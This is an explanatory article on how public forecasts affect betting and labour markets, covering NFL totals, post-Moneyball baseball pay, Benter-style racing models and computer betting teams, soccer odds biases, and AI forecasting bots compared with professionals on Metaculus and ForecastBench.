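Scoring had also risen, so bookmakers raised the average total from 41.6 points to 44.8. By the second period about a quarter of all games had a total of 47.5 or more, so the rule no longer picked out unusual games. Kelly and Chen therefore tried a threshold of 51.5 points, about as far above the new average as 47.5 had been above the old one. This version won only 48.5% of the time, so the rise in scoring doesn't explain why the profit disappeared.

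If customers had learned from the research, fewer of them would have bet on the over. Kelly and Chen checked the share of bets on each side in 3,840 games since 2004. Both before 2010 and afterward, the over drew more than half of the bets in at least three-quarters of the games. The preference for high totals also grew stronger, with each extra point in the total going with a rise in the over's share of bets of 0.78 percentage points before 2010 and 1.01 points from 2010. Kelly and Chen concluded that the bookmakers had changed, not the customers.

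These records count bets rather than dollars, so they could miss a few professionals who bet large sums on the under. The two measures usually agree closely, but a bookmaker may react to a small amount of informed money. Kelly and Chen suggest that competition led bookmakers to accept larger bets, while cheap data and online accounts made it easier for skilled bettors to find and exploit inaccurate totals. A bookmaker that overstates totals to profit from its ordinary customers then risks losing more to the skilled ones. On this account, the public's habits did not affect the final price because a few well-informed bettors, or just the possibility of them, were enough to correct it, much as ten traders in Kyle's model could put most of a forecast into a share price.

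The strategy was in print from 2002 but kept working until 2009, perhaps partly because there was little money to be made from it. The rule produced about 26 bets a season, and someone staking $110 on each would have made $3,650 in nine years, or roughly $400 a year. That is a 14% return on the money staked, but a professional would have needed much larger bets to make it worthwhile, and bookmakers limited bet sizes. A published forecast can therefore stay profitable for years if nobody can earn much from correcting the price.

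Bookmakers apparently no longer distort prices as much as Levitt found they did in the 2001–02 season. Dmochowski did not detect any distortion in the 2026 baseball odds, which weakly supports this.

### What clubs paid baseball players after *Moneyball*

The most famous public forecasting method in American sport was used for hiring players rather than betting. *Moneyball*, a 2003 book by the journalist Michael Lewis, told how the Oakland Athletics won 103 games in 2002, as many as the New York Yankees, with a payroll of about $40 million against the Yankees' $126 million. Oakland had looked for skills that other clubs underpaid. The best known was getting on base, measured by on-base percentage, which is roughly the share of a batter's turns in which he reaches base. It includes walks, which a batter earns by not swinging at bad pitches. Clubs had paid more attention to slugging percentage,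 which measures the bases a player gains from hits, so a home run counts four times as much as a single and a walk counts for nothing.

Once *Moneyball* was published, every club could copy the method, and the pay of players with high on-base percentages should have risen until they were no longer a bargain. Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, reported that this happened almost at once. In data from 1999 to 2004, a point (0.001) of on-base percentage contributed more than twice as much to winning as a point of slugging, but clubs paid more for slugging until 2004, when they paid more for on-base percentage.

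*The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency*, Hakes and Sauer's follow-up paper covering 1986 to 2006, made the correction look less permanent. An extra ten points of on-base percentage went with about 4% more pay in 2004 and 2005, but only 2% in 2006, which was not reliably different from zero. Audette (2020) reproduced the original results in *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer's "An Economic Evaluation"*, then added data up to 2019 and found that the correction did not hold after 2004.

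Two later papers disagreed about free agents, experienced players who can sign with any club and whose pay should therefore follow the market most closely. *Moneyball After 10 Years* (Brown, Link and Rubin, 2017) found that the reward for on-base percentage had increased. *Moneyball and the Baseball Players’ Labor Market* (Holmes, Simmons and Berri) studied free agents signing new contracts and found no long-term change. It did find higher pay for power, measured as bases per hit, and concluded that the market had been efficient both before and after the book.

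*Market Efficiency of Statistics in Major League Baseball* (Rubin, 2013), an undergraduate thesis by a co-author of the first paper, examines the positive result in more detail. It compares contracts that began in 1996–2002 with those that began in 2003–2011. With slugging held constant, each extra point of on-base percentage was associated with 0.27% more pay in the earlier period and 0.63% more in the later one. The difference was statistically clear, while the reward for slugging hardly changed. But the results for single years varied widely, and the link between on-base percentage and pay was strong only in 2004 and 2011. A new labour agreement that shared more revenue with poorer clubs and taxed the highest payrolls also took effect in 2003, so the book was not the only change that year.

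The economist Michael Wenz, reviewing the 2017 paper for Baseball Prospectus, raised other possible causes. Baseball was in the middle of a steroid scandal, which may have made clubs wary of paying for power, and data analysis was spreading in many industries anyway. Wenz also noted that pay had not changed for players who were not yet free agents, even years later.

The disagreement arises partly because the statistics overlap. A single raises both on-base and slugging percentage, and the two have a correlation of 0.75 across teams. This makes it hard to tell which one a club is paying for, and a small change in method can shift the credit from one to the other. Bases per hit, the measure of power that Holmes and colleagues used, overlaps much less with on-base percentage.

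Baumer and Zimbalist (2014), in *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, reduced this problem by treating walks (including times a pitch hits the batter), batting average and power as separate skills. For 1985 to 2012, they estimated how much a 1% improvement in each skill raised a player's pay and the team's runs. Dividing the effect on pay by the effect on runs shows how well clubs paid for each skill relative to what it produced.

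| Seasons | Walks | Power | Batting average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1998–2002 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.55 |
| 2003–2007 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| 2008–2012 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Just before Moneyball was published, clubs paid about three times as much for power as for walks, relative to the runs each produced. The reward for walks then doubled and later fell by a fifth. Baumer and Zimbalist think that clubs had been learning the value of walks for decades, that the book may have sped this up, and that the jump in 2004 went too far. They estimate that a typical free-agent outfielder with ten extra points on his walk rate would have earned about $36,000 more in 2000 and $125,000 more in 2010.

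The table also shows that walks were badly underpaid compared with power but not compared with batting average. Power may deserve its higher pay, because home runs attract spectators and a club earns money from tickets as well as wins. The estimates are uncertain. The rise in pay for walks between 1998–2002 and 2003–2007 is only about one and a half to two times its standard error, depending on the calculation, so it isn't surprising that studies with different players and years disagree.

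In *Moneyball Revisited*, Yashiki and Nakazono (2021) argue that *Moneyball* made baseball pay less efficient. They point out that slugging percentages vary more between players than on-base percentages do, so comparing one point of each is misleading. After putting both on a common scale, they find that slugging contributed more to winning both before and after 2003, but that clubs paid more for it than for on-base percentage only before 2003. By this reasoning, clubs followed a popular idea and ended up underpaying sluggers. But a club choosing between players needs to compare a skill's price with the wins it brings, and changing the scale for both leaves that comparison largely unchanged. Yashiki and Nakazono mainly compare the two statistics' effects on winning, and then their effects on pay, and this is weaker evidence about whether either one is a bargain.

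Players' pay adjusts more slowly than betting odds under any of these accounts. A club may be locked into a contract for years, and clubs have a strong say in the pay of younger players whatever their market value, while a bookmaker can correct wrong odds in a minute. But public knowledge went unused in both markets. According to Wenz, statisticians such as Bill James had shown by the mid-1980s how much on-base percentage matters for scoring runs, yet it took nearly twenty years for a club to build a winning team around it cheaply. The price of that skill changed only when clubs with money to spend acted on the information.

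Baumer and Zimbalist report that clubs have since begun to guard their analysis closely, hoping to benefit from each discovery for as long as possible before the others catch up.

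## What models can still earn after the odds have absorbed public information

Baseball clubs keep their analysis secret because a discovery is worth less once rivals pay for the same players. Bettors who use public ratings have the same problem, but they can measure it by comparing each of a model's predictions with the forecast implied by the odds.

### Testing a model against the odds

A model may predict results far better than guesswork and still add nothing to the odds. To find out, a researcher takes matches that played no part in building the model and fits one equation to their results:

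chance of a win = a + b × (probability from the odds) + c × (probability from the model).

A computer picks the values of a, b and c that best fit the results. If the odds already contain the model's information, c comes out close to zero, however well the model predicts on its own. If c is clearly above zero, the model contains information that the odds don't. Pitcan ran a simple version of this test by blending a goals model with the closing odds, and the model received no weight.

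Letting a and b vary matters because the odds are biased themselves. Hegarty and Whelan (2024), in *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets*, fitted results to the odds alone for 84,230 European soccer matches. A one-point rise in implied probability went with a 1.075-point rise in the actual chance of winning, so the odds slightly overstated outsiders' chances. If b were fixed at 1, a model could get some weight just by rating every outsider a little lower than the odds do, without using any information about the teams.

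Passing the test doesn't guarantee a profit, because the model also has to overcome the margin. If it deserves a weight w next to the odds, a bet breaks even when the model's probability exceeds the implied probability by a proportion of

margin / ((1 − margin) × w).

If the bookmaker's margin is 5% and the model's forecast gets a weight of 20% when averaged with the market's, the model's probability must be at least 26% higher than the market's for a bet to break even. For a team with an implied probability of 40%, the model would have to give at least 50.5%. Gaps that large are rare, and many arise because the model lacks news, such as an injury to the best player.

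Models can improve on the forecasts in racing pools more easily than on those in soccer odds, but betting in the pools costs much more. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) built a model from the characteristics of the horses in 2,700 Korean races. The model was right in 51.2% of races and the pool in 50.3%, but the pool keeps 20% of the money bet.

### Benter's formula

William Benter, a former blackjack player who bet on Hong Kong racing, is the best-known person to turn a small lead of this kind into a fortune. He started from *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, a 1986 paper by Ruth Bolton and Randall Chapman that he found in a university library in Las Vegas. Bolton and Chapman used records of horses and jockeys from 200 races to estimate each runner's chance of winning, then looked for bets where the public was wrong.

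Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a report first published in 1994, explains what was missing. A model of this kind is too optimistic about the horses it likes better than the public does. The public includes people who have watched the horse exercise or heard about a sore leg, so when the two disagree the truth tends to lie in between. Benter therefore added a step that combines them:

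combined chance of horse i = (fᵢ^α × πᵢ^β) / (the same product added up over all the horses in the race).

Here f is the model's probability and π is the public's, taken from the pool. α and β are weights estimated from past races. If α is zero, the model adds nothing to the odds, so estimating α also carries out the test described above.

Suppose a race has three horses and the two weights are both one half.

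| Horse | Public | Model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 45.1% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30.2% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 24.7% |

A pool that keeps 17.5% would pay $4.125 per dollar bet on horse C. Someone who trusted the model alone would expect a profit of 24 cents per dollar and bet heavily, but the expected profit under the combined estimate is only 1.8 cents. Almost all of the apparent edge arose because the model left out information that other bettors had. A bettor who sized bets by the 24-cent figure could go broke even with a useful model.

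Benter reported five seasons of real betting in Hong Kong. Four made money, and the other lost about 20% of its starting capital. Building a database and a model with a significant advantage took roughly five person-years, and making the operation highly profitable took another five. Benter kept re-estimating the model as new races came in. These figures are Benter's own, but later events in Hong Kong make them easy to believe.

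### From two teams to many

Benter's main rival in the early years was a former partner, Alan Woods, whose team used computer code that Benter had written. Woods made $10 million in the 1994–95 season. Some employees moved back and forth between the two teams. One specialist watched films of old races for horses that had lost only because another runner blocked or bumped them, so that the model could correct for bad luck that results tables did not record.

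The method then spread as people left and took their knowledge with them. Shane Dye, a former champion jockey who writes for Idol Horse, says many teams in Hong Kong now use models built on very similar principles. Some teams employ more than 200 people, who watch replays, record how each part of the track is running and collect information from other countries. In one example Dye gives, ordinary bettors mark down a horse that starts from a wide position, but the computer teams back it if it is likely to lead, because it can cross to the front at its own pace.

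Dye says that a horse's odds often fall from 15-to-1 to 5-to-1 in the last minute. In a pool that keeps 17.5%, this means the horse's share of the money has risen from about 5% to about 14%. Dye attributes the fall to several teams calculating roughly the same price and betting towards it at the same time, though spectators tend to suspect a tip from the stable.

Betting teams have good reasons to wait. A team that bets early moves the odds, and other people notice and follow, which worsens the team's price. Waiting also lets staff see how a horse behaves on its way to the start. And anyone using Benter's formula needs the public's probabilities, which are reliable only once most of the public has bet. But if every team waits, none can see what the others are doing, and each risks backing the same horse as four rivals. When too many bettors in a pool act on the same correct forecast, they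 can all lose money.

In *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025) studied late betting using odds recorded about every five minutes in Japan's central horse races from 2004 to 2023. In a typical race, only a quarter of the money had arrived by 20 minutes before the start, and nearly half came in the last five minutes. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen in the last five minutes returned more than those whose odds had risen. At the median odds of 25.5, a 10% fall in that period was worth roughly 3.5 yen per 100 staked. Movements in earlier five-minute periods had no consistent link with returns.

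On average, late money in Japan moved the odds toward the right price but not all the way. If late bettors had routinely crowded onto the same horses and overshot, the horses with falling odds would have returned less than the others. The 20% deduction gives informed bettors a reason to stop betting before the odds are fully corrected, as in the earlier racing-pool example.

Late bettors did better but still lost as a group. Hanyu and colleagues calculated that someone who spread a stake across each race in the same proportions as the last five minutes' money would have made a profit in 5.4% of races, compared with 3.9% for someone who copied the earlier money. Plenty of ordinary bettors also bet late, so these figures understate what the professionals earn.

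### Rebates

A betting site in the United States receives part of the pool's margin (the takeout) for each bet it sends to the track. It can give some of this back to its biggest customers. In an example from the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation's *Takeout 201*, a site is left with $1,500 from a customer's $10,000 of bets, returns $1,000 and makes $500.

Rebates change which forecasts are profitable. A horse with 20% of the money in a pool with a 20% takeout pays $4 per dollar bet. An ordinary bettor breaks even if the horse's true chance of winning is 25%, while a bettor who gets a rebate of ten cents per dollar bet breaks even at 22.5%. If both use a model that correctly puts the chance at 24%, the ordinary bettor loses an average of four cents per dollar and the bettor with the rebate gains six.

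Computer teams appear to depend on this difference. Equibase's *CRW Players Negatively Impacting Payouts* reported a study of betting in March 2016 by Curtis Linnell of the Thoroughbred Racing Protective Bureau, which polices American racing. Computer teams placed between 15.9% and 20.2% of all the money and collected between 17.9% and 23.1% of the winnings. At a 20% takeout, those shares mean the teams got back roughly 90 cents for each dollar they bet, which is a loss before rebates but far better than the 80 cents an average bettor would get. Gramm and McKinney say in *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing* that rebates often return half the takeout, which would bring such a team to about break-even. Each additional cent per dollar that a better model earns would then be profit on an enormous volume of bets.

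Few people can get these terms. Elite Turf Club, a platform through which computer teams bet, described its membership in *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024), a letter to California's racing regulator. Elite had between 12 and 20 members at any time, required each to bet at least $20 million a year after a starting period, and had added fewer than five in four years. New members must build software that sends bets directly to the company processing them. Elite said its members see the same odds at the same moment as everyone else, and that other customers may bet just as fast if they have the technical skill.

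The same letter shows how much the teams' success costs ordinary bettors. Suppose computer teams supply 20% of a $100,000 pool with a 20% takeout, and get back 90 cents on the dollar. They collect $18,000, which is $2,000 more than 20% of the payout. Everyone else gets back $62,000 on $80,000, or 77.5 cents on the dollar instead of 80, an effective takeout of 22.5%.

Elite argues that removing its members would only leave the winnings to the next-best bettors. This is probably partly right, since somebody will always have the best forecast in the pool. But the next-best bettors would be less accurate and most would not get large rebates, so they would bet less. Two racetrack companies own Elite, and it has a clear interest in making this argument.

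### New York's limits on computer betting

The New York Racing Association, which owns a fifth of Elite, has restricted Elite's customers more than any other large American operator has. In 2021 it barred high-speed computer betting from its win pools in the last two minutes before a race. The teams kept making more complicated bets, such as the exacta, which requires the bettor to name the first two horses in order.

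The economists Gramm and McKinney measured the growth of late money in these pools from 2022 to 2025. The share of exacta money arriving in the final update of the odds rose from 17.5% to 44.3%. In the win pool, with its restrictions, it rose only from 11.0% to 16.8%. They also compared two versions of a bet on the winners of five consecutive races. Last-moment money rose from 8.4% to 28.8% of the pool in the early version, which computer teams could enter, and from 2.2% to 9.4% in the late version, which they could not. The rise in the late version shows that ordinary people had started betting later too, but the gap between the two versions suggests that teams supply about a fifth of the money in the early one. For bets on the first three or four horses in order, Gramm and McKinney put the teams' share at 30% to 35% or more, up from about 10% three years earlier. Late money is only a rough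 guide to the teams' share because some of their bets arrive earlier.

In January 2026 NYRA announced that it would extend the limits to its other pools, starting one minute before each race (McKenna, *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity*, 2026). But the rule in force since 11 February covers the last two minutes, according to DRF's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026). During those two minutes nobody may send more than six bets a second.

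The odds became steadier, with the association's measure of swings in the exacta pools falling from 5.95 in January to 2.59 after mid-February. The teams' share of all betting dropped from between 20% and 22% to between 12% and 13%. About 20 teams had been betting in New York, and two that left altogether accounted for most of the decline. Most of the others now bet just before the cutoff, and quite a few keep betting at the slower speed afterwards. The two that left probably got a large part of their edge from seeing the odds at the last moment, while the teams that stayed must think their forecasts are worth something without that.

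The association's first-quarter betting fell 23.9% from the year before, but it had lost nine days of racing to the weather, and the teams accounted for only five percentage points of the fall. *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (Thoroughbred Daily News, 2026) reported that computer betting fell by 44.7% at the five-day Belmont festival in June, while total betting rose. Halfway through the Saratoga meeting, the teams had bet $27.9 million less than the year before and everyone else $26.1 million more. Total betting for the whole meeting reached a record $905 million.

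Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026) asks how the association classifies a known computer team that keeps placing six bets a second. If it counts that money as ordinary betting, part of the apparent growth among ordinary customers comes only from reclassifying the team's bets. Weather and field size also affect betting, so a single summer can't show that the limits caused the record.

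Panelists at Saratoga in August disagreed about whether early betting by computer teams helps anyone else. *Success of CAW Guardrails at Saratoga Garners Attention* reports that Christian Hellmers, a professional bettor, wanted the teams to bet first, so that their money sets the odds and everyone else can decide using odds they can rely on. Don Johnson, who belongs to a computer team, replied that skilled bettors coming afterwards would like mostly the same horses and find their value already gone. The two claims are compatible, because forcing the teams to bet early gives the public their forecast in the form of accurate odds but leaves little for anyone else to win by using it.

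### College basketball ratings and the point spread

Most public models are run without rebates or replay analysts. The best known in American college basketball is KenPom, the ratings that Ken Pomeroy has published since the early 2000s. KenPom measures how many points each team scores and concedes per 100 possessions, adjusted for the strength of opponents, and subtracts the second number from the first to get the team's overall rating.

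If a team rated +25 points per 100 possessions plays at home against one rated +15, and each is likely to have 68 possessions, the difference in ratings is worth 6.8 points. Home advantage adds about three, so the forecast is a win by about ten. Anyone can compare this forecast with the point spread, and bookmakers and professional bettors do.

If the spread is eight, KenPom's forecast differs from it by two points. College basketball results typically land about 11 points either side of the spread, so each point of error in the spread changes the chance of winning the bet by about 3.6 percentage points. A bettor who must win 52.4% of the time to break even therefore needs spreads that are wrong by at least two-thirds of a point. If KenPom deserved a 20% weight next to the spread, a two-point gap would mean an expected error of 0.4 points, too small for a profitable bet. The gap would have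 to exceed 3.3 points, and a gap that large often means that a player is injured or has just returned.

Ratings are more useful where there are no odds yet. The statisticians Michael Lopez and Gregory Matthews entered a contest to forecast the 2014 men's college basketball tournament. *Building an NCAA Men's Basketball Predictive Model and Quantifying Its Success* (2015) describes their entry, which combined bookmakers' spreads with efficiency ratings like Pomeroy's. Entrants had to give a probability for every possible pairing, including games that no bookmaker had priced because the teams weren't yet known. Theirs was the most accurate of about 400 entries. Lopez and Matthews then simulated the tournament many times and found that, even on the most favourable assumptions, they'd had only about a 12% chance of winning the contest.

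*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets, polls and statistical models on thousands of sports events and film openings, and found little difference in accuracy between markets and simple models. In professional football, the betting market predicted score differences only about 3% more accurately than a model with three parameters, and about 1% more accurately than a poll of fans. Nearly all the predictive power in these fields came from two or three pieces of information.

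Even the market usually misses football results by more than ten points, so a 3% difference in error is less than half a point. Someone who only wants to know the likely winner loses almost nothing by using the free model, but a bettor needs a model that improves on the market by more than the bookmaker's margin.

### Shots, ratings and soccer odds

Soccer has few goals, so a team can play well for weeks and still lose. Expected goals is a statistic meant to reduce the effect of this luck. It gives each shot a probability of scoring, based on thousands of earlier shots from similar positions. A penalty counts for about three-quarters of a goal and a long-distance shot for a few hundredths. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of goals a team's chances would produce on average. A team that lost 1–0 after creating chances worth two goals is likely to be better than its results, and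 early users of the statistic could hope to spot this before the odds reflected it.

The hope depends on the people who set the odds looking only at scores, which is no longer plausible in the bigger leagues. Pitcan's shots-on-target model, a rougher version of the same idea, added no predictive information to the closing odds. Bookmakers and professional bettors buy more detailed shot data than the public sees, and they had such data before the public did.

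Constantinou (2022), in *Investigating the efficiency of the Asian handicap football betting market*, tests a football model and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The model rates each team at home and away, updates the ratings after every match, and predicts possession, then shots, then shots on target, then goals. Constantinou tested it on 13 seasons of the English Premier League, against both ordinary odds and the Asian handicap, a bet that deducts goals from the stronger team's score. Constantinou found inefficiencies in both markets and saw them as opportunities to beat the odds.

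These tests may overstate what a bettor could have earned, however. They covered every possible threshold for how far the model must differ from the odds to trigger a bet, and identified the ones with the highest return and the highest profit. A bettor would have had to choose a threshold beforehand. The tests also used the best odds available from any bookmaker, not only the average.

Hegarty and Whelan warn against relying on the best odds. A bookmaker may post unusually generous odds on one match to attract new customers but accept only small stakes at those odds. Someone who regularly takes the best odds also risks losing their account. Using average closing odds and the pattern they had found in past results, they identified 343 bets with an expected profit among 252,690 soccer bets. They could be statistically confident that the profit was real for only 14 of these. In tennis they found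 94 out of 111,976 and were confident about none.

Short tests make it harder to tell a real edge from luck. At fair odds of 3, the return on a single bet has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the stake. With one bet on each of the 380 matches in a Premier League season, the average return has a standard deviation of about 7%, so a worthless model facing no margin would gain more than 7% in about one season out of six. Establishing a real edge of 3% with reasonable confidence takes around 8,900 bets, or 23 seasons. A student who reports a 15% return from expected goals over half a season therefore has little evidence of an edge, and by the time anyone had collected enough bets, the odds would probably have changed.

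### The bias against outsiders

The clearest lasting error in the odds is that outsiders are poor value. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, sorted soccer bets by implied probability. The tenth with the lowest probabilities, averaging 14%, lost 17 cents on the dollar, while the tenth with the highest, averaging 63%, lost two cents. Even bets on the most extreme favourites did not make a profit, so knowing about the bias only helps people lose less.

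Outsiders remain overpriced, even though everybody in the business knows about the bias, partly because bettors would usually lose money by correcting it. A customer can't sell outsiders to the bookmaker, so has to back the favourites instead, and most bookmakers' margins are large enough to turn that into a small loss.

Disagreement among bettors can also sustain the bias. Whelan illustrates Mukhtar Ali's 1977 argument with a two-sided contest in a betting pool. Suppose the favourite's true chance is 90%, and bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 85% and 95%. At fair odds, half would think the favourite good value and half would prefer the outsider, so equal money would go to each side. But a pool with equal money on each side pays equal odds, which can't be fair when one side wins nine times in ten. The odds on the favourite have to become more generous, and those on the outsider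 worse, until the money matches the odds.

With a 5% deduction, Whelan's version of the model gives decimal odds of 1.10 on the favourite and 6.97 on the outsider. The favourite returns 99 cents per dollar on average and the outsider 70 cents. The outsider returns less because the people who bet on it are the ones who most overestimate its chances, even though nobody in the model enjoys risk and the crowd's estimates are right on average.

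If a public model narrows people's estimates to between 87% and 93%, the same equations suggest that the outsider's return improves to 77 cents. But the share of people who want to bet falls from 47% to 12%, because fewer disagree with the odds by enough to overcome the deduction. In these equations, a widely shared forecast makes prices fairer mainly by leaving fewer people with a reason to bet.

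Hegarty and Whelan compared two betting markets on the same soccer matches. They found no bias against outsiders in the Asian handicap odds, and customers lost less there than on ordinary bets. They attribute this to differences between the bookmakers in the two markets. Those differences also determine what happens to a bettor who wins.

### Where the advantage moves

Suppose several people have the same forecast for an event whose implied probability, with the margin removed, is 50%. The accuracy they need to break even depends on where they bet.

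| Where the bet is placed | True chance needed |
|---|---|
| Racing pool, 20% takeout | 62.5% |
| The same pool with a 10% rebate | 56.3% |
| Bookmaker offering 1.91 on each side | 52.4% |
| Kalshi, after its fee | 51.8% |
| Exchange with a 1.6% margin | 50.8% |

If the true chance is 52%, the forecast makes money in the last two places and loses it in the others. Once everyone has the same model, lower costs can be worth more than a better model. Making money at the low-cost venues still isn't easy, because cheap betting attracts professionals and prices there already contain more information.

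Some of the bookmakers with the weakest odds also stop winners from betting. Hegarty and Whelan divide online bookmakers into two kinds. Soft bookmakers, the traditional European firms, charge high margins, spend heavily on advertising and restrict customers who consistently win. Sharp bookmakers, such as Pinnacle, charge low margins, accept professional bettors and use their bets to improve the odds.

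In *Beating the Bookies with Their Own Numbers* (2017), Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner bet on soccer without a model of the game. They averaged many bookmakers' odds, adjusted for the margin, to estimate the chance of each result, and bet whenever one bookmaker offered much better odds than that estimate justified. If the market average puts a team's chance at 50% and one firm offers decimal odds of 2.10, the bet has an expected profit of five cents per dollar.

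In ten years of past odds, this strategy would have returned 3.5% on 56,435 bets. Kaunitz and colleagues then bet real money for five months and made about $960 on 265 bets, before bookmakers began to limit their stakes and the betting became impractical. That is far too few bets to prove the size of the edge, but the limits suggest that the bookmakers recognised what was happening. Anyone who could calculate an average could make the same forecast for free. The profit came from being able to bet at the one wrong price, and the bookmakers could take that ability away.

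Pools do not have this problem, because the operator earns the same deduction whoever wins and so has a reason to keep a heavy bettor. But a racing pool pays winners out of other customers' stakes, so the operator may intervene when those customers start leaving, as happened in New York.

Models can also profit from timing, though usually only briefly. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* reports that baseball odds at the start of weekend day games were worse forecasts than the odds 90 minutes earlier, even though more information had become available. A bettor with a sound public model could do well then, provided the odds had moved for reasons other than news. A broad study of European soccer by Winkelmann and colleagues, quoted by Hegarty and Whelan, found that most profitable opportunities were short-lived and did not recur consistently across leagues.

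An advantage from new data lasts longer, because rivals have to collect the data themselves. The Hong Kong teams, for example, employ people to watch how a horse walks to the start. But each bet reveals some of what the teams know, and sharp bookmakers such as Pinnacle are set up to use that information. They let skilled customers win small amounts, move their odds in response, and sell the resulting probabilities to soft bookmakers, which can then price the same match without their own forecaster.

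## AI forecasters on prediction markets

Soft bookmakers soon close the accounts of bettors who keep winning, but prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket have little reason to turn winners away. AI forecasters can trade there for as long as they make money, and their results so far give some idea of how long an advantage from AI lasts.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that takes it through a research routine. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the routine used by the company Cassi AI. The system splits the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects recent information, and filters out anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts from what is left, and another model reviews their reasoning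 and sets a final probability.

Much simpler versions also work. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the bots that the forecasting website Metaculus runs for comparison. Each bot searches for news, makes five forecasts from the same instructions and submits a combination of them. The instructions tell the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not happen, and remind it that the world usually changes slowly.

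A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so averaging several attempts helps. If each attempt is off by about ten percentage points and the errors are independent, the average of five is off by about 4.5 points. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the attempts share.

Language models also tend to give related events inconsistent probabilities. Lee and colleagues report that the bot that won one Metaculus contest did well by tackling this problem. When asked whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn, for example, it would also consider summer and winter.

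For a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked two commercial AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, the aim of a new project backed by Silicon Valley philanthropists. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Its stated reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of vaccine research had failed, and that few people would use a daily nasal spray against a mild illness. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording.

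Nobody can check these answers until 2040, but their agreement would matter to a trader today. If Kalshi listed the question at 20 cents, customers of both companies would want to bet against it and would compete for the same profit, despite paying for different products.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Early tests often made AI forecasters look more accurate than they were. Lee and colleagues explain that some tests used events the models had already read about in training, and others let the models find articles published after the outcome. Metaculus avoids both problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

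In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so that a bot can't qualify through luck on the questions that count. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column converts them into probabilities.

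| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome where professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). But the p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the result is consistent with the professionals being about six points better or six points worse. When Wilson ranked everybody individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

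A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Many of the 274 have weak models or do poor research. Metaculus normally combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which is mediocre when most of the forecasts are. Adding bots would help more if they made different mistakes. Someone who asks a few dozen AI systems and takes the middle answer may get a worse forecast than someone who asks a few good ones.

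Good bots are easy to find, though. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament, and Wilson could not clearly separate those ten from one another. The bot in 11th place was open source, so anyone could copy it. A forecaster not far below the professionals is almost publicly available, like the basketball ratings that anyone can compare with the point spread.

The Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, shows similar progress. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first place and four other places in the top ten on 20 August. A year earlier de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with Preseen, wrote that language models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville now thinks their main advantage is how much research they can do, since a bot can finish in half an hour what would take a person a week. For one question,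 Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

### Parity with skilled people, but rarely an edge over the price

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. The best, from Cassi, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Overall, the institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind.

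The human forecasts in this comparison are old and few. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have been settled. The AI systems have answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 group worked largely alone and hardly updated its forecasts, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

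For a trader, the market price is the better benchmark. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the price on the day their forecasts were due. After correcting for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Many entries gave forecasts close to the market price that the benchmark had supplied.

Cassi and the superforecasters had the two best results. Taken alone, each beat the price by more than luck would easily explain, and Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the price's. This lead is surprisingly large, because an error in the price raises its expected Brier score by the square of the error. A lead of 0.022 therefore means that prices were typically wrong by at least about 15 percentage points. Even the low end of the uncertainty range, 0.0055, implies errors of seven points. Such errors are more plausible on Metaculus and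 Manifold, where nobody earns real money by correcting a forecast, than on Polymarket, which also supplies questions. Cassi's lead may therefore exaggerate what it could earn by trading.

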